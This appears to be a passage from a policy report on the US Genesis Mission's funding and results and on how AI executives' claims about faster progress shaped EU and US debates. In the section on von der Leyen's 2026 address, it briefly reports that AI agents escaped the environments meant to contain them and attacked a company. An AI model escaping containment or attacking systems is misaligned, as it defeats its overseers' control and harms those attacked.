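IFP wants more targets of this kind and fewer challenges. It points out that the Manhattan Project had one goal, while the Genesis Mission had 26 when the department published its list in February 2026. By November, Gil was talking about 33, according to Black Engineer's *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE’s Genesis Mission*.

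### Money and results after one year

The Department of Energy announced its first awards, worth $320 million, in December 2025. Zhang notes that the awards seemed to combine new work with programmes already planned, since some of the competitions had opened in 2024. In July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 agencies, and the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) named the first winners of a competition open to teams from laboratories, universities and companies.

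In October the department added 12 larger awards worth $159 million, described in ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*. One team will use a computer model of a fusion device to plan its operation. Another, at Fermilab, wants to cut the time needed to design chips from months to minutes, for chips that survive intense cold and radiation. A third will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold, which might give AI the kind of data that made AlphaFold possible.

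By then the department had chosen 297 projects from more than 5,000 proposals. According to UA.News' *US DOE announces $159M in AI grants for science*, first-year spending would total $434 million, and most of the projects were nine-month grants issued in July. Those grants will run until about April 2027, so their results can't yet provide much evidence about the doubling.

FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that the department had unveiled its platform and that teams had made hundreds of datasets usable by AI. Gil told FedScoop that many datasets and scientific instruments still needed work, and that "we are limited by funding". Both houses of Congress had rejected a $1.2 billion request for a new office of AI and quantum computing. A Senate draft allowed at most about $468 million for work related to the mission.

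The department also wants about 100 doctoral students to finish in four years instead of six or seven. The Vanguard USA's *DOE picks 67 early career scientists for $96M in awards* puts the planned cost at up to $100 million. The four-year target is easy to check, but a student who finishes sooner may have learned less.

### Medicine and weapons in one programme

Other agencies have joined with their own programmes, including the Bio Genesis Mission at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. NIH's *Statement on the Launch of the Bio Genesis Mission* promises that science will move "at the speed patients deserve". The programme's work includes predicting how living systems behave, finding new uses for existing drugs and using AI to look for treatments for childhood cancer. The health department will provide patient data and a network of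 cancer centres, and the Energy Department will provide supercomputers.

These promises are much more cautious than those AI companies make about the same diseases. The White House list includes finding the causes of chronic disease and bringing new therapies to patients quickly and safely, but it gives no speed-up factor or date for a cure. An official who promised to cure cancer by 2036 would have to explain to Congress how clinical trials could finish in time.

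The same White House list includes faster weapons development. The Energy Department, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, plans to work with the Department of War on using AI agents to "compress the design, testing, and certification" of nuclear and conventional weapon components. Other challenges are meant to defend against such dangers by detecting biological threats early or tracing nuclear material to its source. MacAskill and Moorhouse warned that rapid progress would bring new weapons as well as new medicines, possibly before the defences were ready. The mission speeds up work on weapons, medicines and defences together, and the order's timetable does not put the defences first.

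The Department of Energy has also adopted the industry's vocabulary. Its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, for the technology its grants will support. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. Researchers funded by the October awards will use SI to study ways of extracting rare-earth elements and to design chips. A reader who knows only the older meaning could easily think that the government already has AI far more capable than its scientists.

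### Cuts to other research

The administration proposed cutting other science spending while launching the mission. At the December 2025 hearing, Representative Deborah Ross, a Democrat who welcomed the mission, said the president's budget request would cut the Energy Department's Office of Science by 7 percent. She added the administration had ended billions of dollars in grants and "fired world-class scientists".

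Supporters could argue that better tools make up for a smaller budget. Norbert Holtkamp, the director of Fermilab, argued along these lines in November 2026, when he said that "to do more with less" the laboratories had to use common resources more efficiently and adopt these tools. If productivity grew by the 7.2 percent a year that the doubling goal requires, the first year's gain would nearly cancel a 7 percent cut, since 0.93 × 1.072 is about 0.997. But the cut would take effect at once, and if AI added nothing that year, the office would pay for about 7 percent less research.

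The office faced a proposed cut, but Black Engineer reports that its funding reached $8.4 billion in 2026. It is less clear whether the mission is taking money from other research within that total. In Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis.

IFP's account of the budget gives this worry some support. The first awards and the competition that followed were worth $614 million together. A law passed in July 2025 had provided $265 million for AI work at the department, so at least $349 million had to come from elsewhere. IFP says most of the money came from the department's regular budget, including money for work the Office of Science was already funding, and from the laboratories' own research funds. Some of this may be old projects under a new name, in which case nobody lost a grant, but the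 mission is smaller than it looks.

Farren Isaacs, a synthetic biologist at Yale, told NPR he learned in January 2026 that he could not renew a federal grant because its programme was ending. He then won Genesis funding, as Riddle (2026) reports in *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science*. He called himself fortunate because his laboratory was already developing AI to design genomes. A scientist whose field has little data, or whose questions don't suit AI, could not have done the same.

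Patrick McCray, a historian of science at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told NPR that the projects were worthwhile but that the administration's plan left out large areas, including much of the social sciences. He counted more than 100 references to AI and none to climate in the report on a "golden age" of science that Kratsios published in July. The mission does fund some related work, including a challenge that would train AI on observations of the atmosphere to predict water supplies. McCray's count may therefore be a better guide to the administration's language than to every grant, but scientists would still notice that language when choosing what to propose.

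IFP also warns that AI will not speed up every field equally, because some still lack the data or instruments AI needs. IFP wants the department to keep paying for small, early projects, and credits such investments with helping to produce CRISPR and AlphaFold. Moving money towards fields that AI can already help could therefore reduce the discoveries that later AI depends on.

### Dependence on suppliers

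The official website lists eight collaborators, including Nvidia, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Anthropic has also signed an agreement with the department. A wider consortium grew from about 40 organisations in July 2026 to about 70 in November. Its members contribute computing power, technical help and the use of AI models, and get access to the department's data, expertise and facilities in return.

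Companies have promised $2.5 billion in such contributions, more than five times what the Senate draft would allow for the mission in a year. That figure may overstate what the companies are giving up, because spare computing time costs them less to provide than its list price. A laboratory that builds its methods around one company's model may find it expensive to switch once the free access ends. Gil worked at IBM, another of the eight, for more than two decades before he joined the government.

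IFP replies that not working with private companies could be worse. The companies already lead in AI for science and have more money and computing power than federal researchers, so the government would fall behind without them. IFP wants agreements under which public scientists learn from the companies, rather than ones that only give the companies money and data.

### The case for public money

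The mission could be worth its cost even if it falls far short of doubling research productivity. Five billion dollars is half a percent of what the United States spends on research in a year. If the money made all American research half a percent more productive for one year, the gain would equal the cost, assuming research is worth what people pay for it. But that change is far too small to detect with the measures Gil has proposed, so the public might never know whether the mission was worth its cost.

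Public investment makes most sense for things that are useful at any speed of progress and that companies have little reason to provide. Brookhaven National Laboratory helped set up the public database of protein structures in 1971, half a century before AlphaFold was trained on it. Biologists used the database throughout that time, which justified it without any forecast of AlphaFold. The RNA database that the mission is paying for could be just as useful if AI progress slows, whereas a specialised AI model may be out of date within a few years.

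Kratsios (2026), in testimony to the House science committee, based the administration's case on the "belief" that AI tools can rapidly accelerate science. He also argued that hard scientific problems would test new AI methods and so improve AI. His wider plan doesn't depend on AI accelerating science. He wants faster grants, longer grants, and ways for a reviewer to back an unconventional proposal that a committee would reject, which could all help a scientist who never uses AI.

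The idea has support beyond one party. The Biden administration proposed a similar programme, though it never got past planning. IFP thinks Congress should fund the Genesis Mission once the department sets out clear goals, a way to measure them and a spending plan. It warns that overpromising and failing to deliver would make Congress less willing to fund the department's AI research in future.

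## How the framing reached legislators

In the Genesis Mission, officials set their own target for faster science. Politicians in Brussels and Washington also used AI executives' claims about speed in arguments over budgets and laws. Legislators may quote such a claim, put its subject on their agenda, or decide something differently because of it. It is easy to show that a politician repeated a claim, but showing that it changed a decision requires knowing what the politician would have done without it.

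### "Already next year"

In May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission (the European Union's executive), told a conference on the EU budget that when officials negotiated the current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She said they now expected it "already next year" (von der Leyen, 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*).

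Von der Leyen was arguing for a more flexible EU budget. The EU plans its budget seven years at a time, and officials had designed the current one in 2019 and 2020. They allocated 90 percent of it in advance, and the flexible part has been worth less than 4 percent. She said nobody could know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget, so the EU should be able to move money quickly. She also cited storms, floods and heatwaves as reasons for flexibility, and had already mentioned the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. Her case would stand without the sentence about AI, so it is hard to believe that the forecast changed what the Commission proposed.

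Her statement moved up the date when AI would approach human reasoning, but left open how much faster science would go afterwards. It also did not imply that AI progress had sped up. If the work remaining in 2020 really would have taken until 2050 at the expected pace, finishing it by 2026 would require going five times as fast. But if forecasters had overestimated how much work was left, AI could have got there in six years without any acceleration.

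Officials understandably conflate when AI will arrive with how much it will speed up science, because an early date and a fast rate can both make a seven-year plan obsolete. Suppose AI that can do research arrives in 2026 and science then goes ten times as fast. The next EU budget, for 2028 to 2034, would have to cover 70 years of progress. If the same AI arrives in 2050, the budget would cover only seven, however fast science goes later. A planner needs both figures to know how much will change by 2034. Von der Leyen gave only the date, shortly after saying that technological change was "faster than ever".

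### The Commission's sources

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission what evidence supported the sentence and waited about three months for an answer. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the Commission cited professional knowledge and the scientific literature, and named four experts: Amodei, Altman, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the University of Montréal. Von der Leyen's "next year" was at the early end of the range Amodei had given in Davos in January 2025.

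On 10 November 2025, the ICCL published a letter asking Ursula von der Leyen to withdraw the statement. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) counted 73 signatories from Europe, the UK and North America, and within a week there were more than 200. In a passage reproduced in peberanek's Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), the signatories called the executives' remarks "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" and wrote that repeating them without independent checks damaged Europe's credibility as a source of scientific knowledge. According to Combs's *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (2025), they also worried that a Commission that relied on AI executives would be less able to regulate their companies.

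When the signatories described the Commission's sources, they named the three executives but not Bengio, which made the sources look more one-sided than they were. Still, one academic is a poor substitute for a survey of the field. Combs's headline exaggerates in the other direction. Von der Leyen did not mention superintelligence in her speech. She spoke of AI that approaches human reasoning, which is a much weaker claim.

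The Commission replied that it was not predicting human-level AI next year. A spokesperson told RTÉ that progress was "moving faster than older forecasts suggested" and that responsible planning had to stay flexible and prepare for different scenarios rather than guess the future (*Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*).

In this reply, the Commission gave up most of the forecast without retracting it. Von der Leyen had predicted that AI would "approach" human reasoning in 2026, though it could do that and still fall short. The point about flexibility is sound and is the standard defence of preparedness writing, but it doesn't depend on knowing the date, so the Commission could have made it in May without quoting anyone's timeline.

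Later events, such as OpenAI's mathematical results of autumn 2026, make von der Leyen's forecast look less foolish than it did to the signatories. But she never said what would count as approaching human reasoning, so nobody can check whether the forecast came true. In June 2026, Amodei still thought powerful AI was a year or two away. The complaint about her method holds whether or not she was right.

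Shrishak and Birhane, two of the people behind the letter, argue in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025) that such claims have already shaped policy. They quote the AI Continent plan, in which the Commission expects the next generation of models to bring "a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence". They also criticise an "AI first" policy of asking organisations to consider AI whenever they make strategic decisions, an in-house AI tool that will cost the Commission about €7 million over three years, and a plan to triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Data centres already used 22 percent of Ireland's electricity in 2024.

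The quotation shows that an official plan used the industry's vocabulary. The link between that vocabulary and spending is weaker. An office can find a writing assistant useful without believing that AI will soon reason like a person, and a government can want data centres because its companies rent computing power from abroad.

The ICCL also complained to the European Ombudsman about the Commission's reply to its request. According to RTÉ, at least one link in the reply came from ChatGPT. That suggests somebody at the Commission used ChatGPT while answering a question about the Commission's reliance on AI companies, but it does not show that ChatGPT chose the experts.

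### Ten years without state AI laws

In the month of von der Leyen's speech, the US Congress was debating a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The House of Representatives passed it as part of President Trump's budget bill, and Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, championed it in the Senate. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reports that his committee's version tied the ban to $500 million in new broadband funding.

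Amodei opposed the ban in a *New York Times* article in June. He wrote that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years and that "in 10 years, all bets are off", according to Quartz. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* reports that he understood why supporters wanted to avoid inconsistent state laws, which might burden companies and make it harder for the United States to compete with China. But he called a ten-year ban "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology moving so fast.

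If Amodei's forecast of faster science is right, a ten-year ban could span far more than ten years' worth of progress. If the ban had begun in mid-2025, powerful AI arrived in mid-2027, and progress then ran at ten times its normal rate in every field that states regulate, two ordinary years and eight fast ones would bring 82 years' worth of change before any state could respond. The total would be 55 years if powerful AI arrived in mid-2030, and only ten if it arrived after the ban ended. Amodei argued for the tenfold rate only in biology, so these are upper estimates, but his predicted arrival date for powerful AI is enough to give his objection some force.

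Rapid AI progress could also be an argument for the ban. If the United States and China are in a close race, losing a year to conflicting state rules does more harm when AI is improving quickly. By Reason's count, nearly 100 state AI laws would remain in force after the ban failed, and nearly 1,000 more were pending. Supporters of the ban saw these as obstacles to American companies, while opponents saw them as evidence that the states were acting and Congress was not.

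Fast progress can make a state law obsolete too, which supports Cruz's side. But a state can amend its own law, whereas under the ban it would have had to wait until 2035 or persuade Congress to act sooner. Amodei's argument was therefore strongest against the length of the ban and the absence of anything to replace it. He wrote that without a federal plan the country would get "the worst of both worlds". He wanted Congress and the White House to create a national transparency standard, and did not argue that states should always have final authority.

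### The Senate vote

On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The outcome was more contested than the margin suggests, because the Republican majority was slim and every Democrat opposed the ban, so the decision depended on a few Republicans. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reports that Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had agreed with Cruz on a weaker version and then abandoned the deal. With her support gone, Cruz himself voted to remove the ban, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

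The budget bill also had few votes to spare. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now* reports that senators removed the ban during 27 hours of votes on amendments and then passed the bill 51 to 50, with Vice President J. D. Vance breaking the tie. Republican leaders had a strong reason to drop anything that might lose them a vote, whatever they thought about AI.

Most of the reasons opponents gave in public concerned known harms. Blackburn said the compromise could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*. She wanted Congress to pass its own laws on children's safety and online privacy before it stopped the states from passing theirs. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who sponsored the amendment with her, spoke of state consumer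 protection laws covering robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Like the ban's supporters, Cantwell wanted to move fast, and she favored a federal framework that would accelerate American leadership in AI.

Other Republicans worried about jobs, the rights of states, and the internet grants that the ban put at risk. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports that most Republican governors signed a letter against the ban, and that parents whose children had died after being harmed online asked senators to remove it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican member of the House, made the remark closest to Amodei's argument. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful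 bill* (2025) quotes her as saying, "Federalism is preserved and humans are safe for now."

Amodei published his article in the weeks before the vote, and the Senate did what he wanted, but that is weak evidence that he changed the result. The governors had more direct influence over Republican senators, and the senators' objections to deepfakes in 2025 did not depend on a forecast about 2035. His argument may still have helped, since politicians do not always cite every argument that influences them. It was unusual for the head of an AI company to oppose a rule that would have spared his company from state regulation, though critics who suspect him of wanting rules that hurt his rivals would attribute his opposition to self-interest.

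The dispute continued after the vote. In December 2025, Sanders and Schneier (2025) again argued against federal limits on state AI laws in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*. They wrote about the industry's energy use, its use of creators' work, unemployment and harm to mental health, and complained that Congress seemed unable to act. In June 2026, Amodei asked Congress for binding federal rules, including a power to block dangerous models.

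### From "next year" to "pace the frontier"

In September 2026, von der Leyen again cited the heads of AI companies, this time as a reason to slow down. In her State of the Union address to the European Parliament, four days after Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", she said the chief executives of the most advanced companies had told the EU that it was time to slow down self-improving models and "to pace the frontier". Eunews' *AI and climate* (2026) quotes her conclusion: "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too."

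She had borrowed both the essay's argument and its phrase, and her staff repeated the phrase in a list of planned initiatives. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) promises to bring together the main AI laboratories to discuss how Europe can "support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier". The executives had therefore influenced the Commission's agenda as well as its speeches.

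Von der Leyen said developers had been raising the alarm since the attack on Hugging Face, and she pointed to AI agents that had escaped from the environments meant to contain them. She might have asked for the meeting after those incidents even if Amodei had never written his essay. The measures she proposed were modest. According to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026), she offered partnerships and a meeting in response to the hacking she feared. The partnerships, with Canada, the UK and others, would cover testing models and giving early warning of dangers.

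Someone who objected to her sources in 2025 could object again, because she was still relying on what the companies said, and a common limit on the pace of development could favour whichever company was ahead. The Commission would still have needed independent advice on whether slowing down was necessary and how to do it.

On 13 November, the leaders of the EU's 27 countries met in Dublin for their first summit on AI. António Costa, who chairs their meetings, had written that a dedicated discussion at their level was "now needed". According to *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026), Arthur Mensch and Geoffrey Hinton were to brief them. Mensch runs Mistral, the French company that many Europeans hope will reduce their dependence on American AI. Hinton won a Nobel Prize for research that led to modern AI and is now one of the best-known people warning about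 it.

Competitiveness nevertheless came first on the agenda. The Commission wanted seven "gigafactories", large data centres for training advanced models, but member states were still arguing over how much to spend on competitiveness in the next budget, the one for which von der Leyen had made her forecast 18 months earlier. Any urgency the forecast had created was not enough to bring them to an agreement.

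The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reports that the leaders agreed to return to AI on 5 February 2027, which was their main agreement on the subject. Von der Leyen said after the meeting that the EU was mobilising about €30 billion for the gigafactories and that technological independence would need at least €500 billion of investment.

Later that month in Brussels, von der Leyen said that Europe might be behind in developing the most advanced models and needed to go faster. TRT Haber's *AB hızla sanayide yapay zekayı kullanmayı planlıyor* reports that she wanted European innovations to reach hospitals, factories and farms within months instead of years. She was speaking as she received a report on industrial AI. According to the report, 59 notable AI models were developed in the United States the year before, 35 in China and two in Europe,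 including the UK.

These positions are compatible if the leading companies slow down while Europe catches up and puts existing AI to use. They are harder to reconcile if Europe's own models reach the frontier, because a common limit would then apply to them too. Despite the prospect of faster cures and the danger of runaway AI, von der Leyen's reasons for speed were still mostly about power. She recalled that the United States had restricted foreign access to its most advanced models in June and that China had proposed export controls in October. She warned that a Europe dependent on foreign AI would be at the mercy of others.

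### Testing whether the framing changes minds

No experiment appears to have tested how claims of compressed progress affect legislators, or whether it matters if the claims are presented as promises or warnings. The episodes in Brussels and Washington cannot substitute for such an experiment. Von der Leyen moved from an early date to a call for caution, but in between, the AI systems had changed, agents had attacked a company, and the executives she quoted had changed their message.

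A useful experiment would give officials the same facts about AI and randomly vary what they read next. Some would read that a century of medical progress could arrive in a decade, some that a century of new dangers could, and some nothing about speed. All would then divide a budget or vote on a rule, so the researchers could measure decisions as well as concern. The experiment should also separately vary when AI is predicted to arrive and how much it is predicted to speed up progress, to find out whether officials react differently to AI that arrives next year and AI that makes science ten times as fast.

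Legislators are hard to study this way because there are so few of them. Researchers would need nearly 390 people to read each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in support for a rule from 50 to 60 percent. Comparing two versions would take about 775 people, more than the 535 voting members of Congress. Researchers could recruit state legislators, officials or members of the public instead, but they would not face the pressures that senators faced in July 2025, when their governors opposed the ban and the budget bill depended on a single vote.
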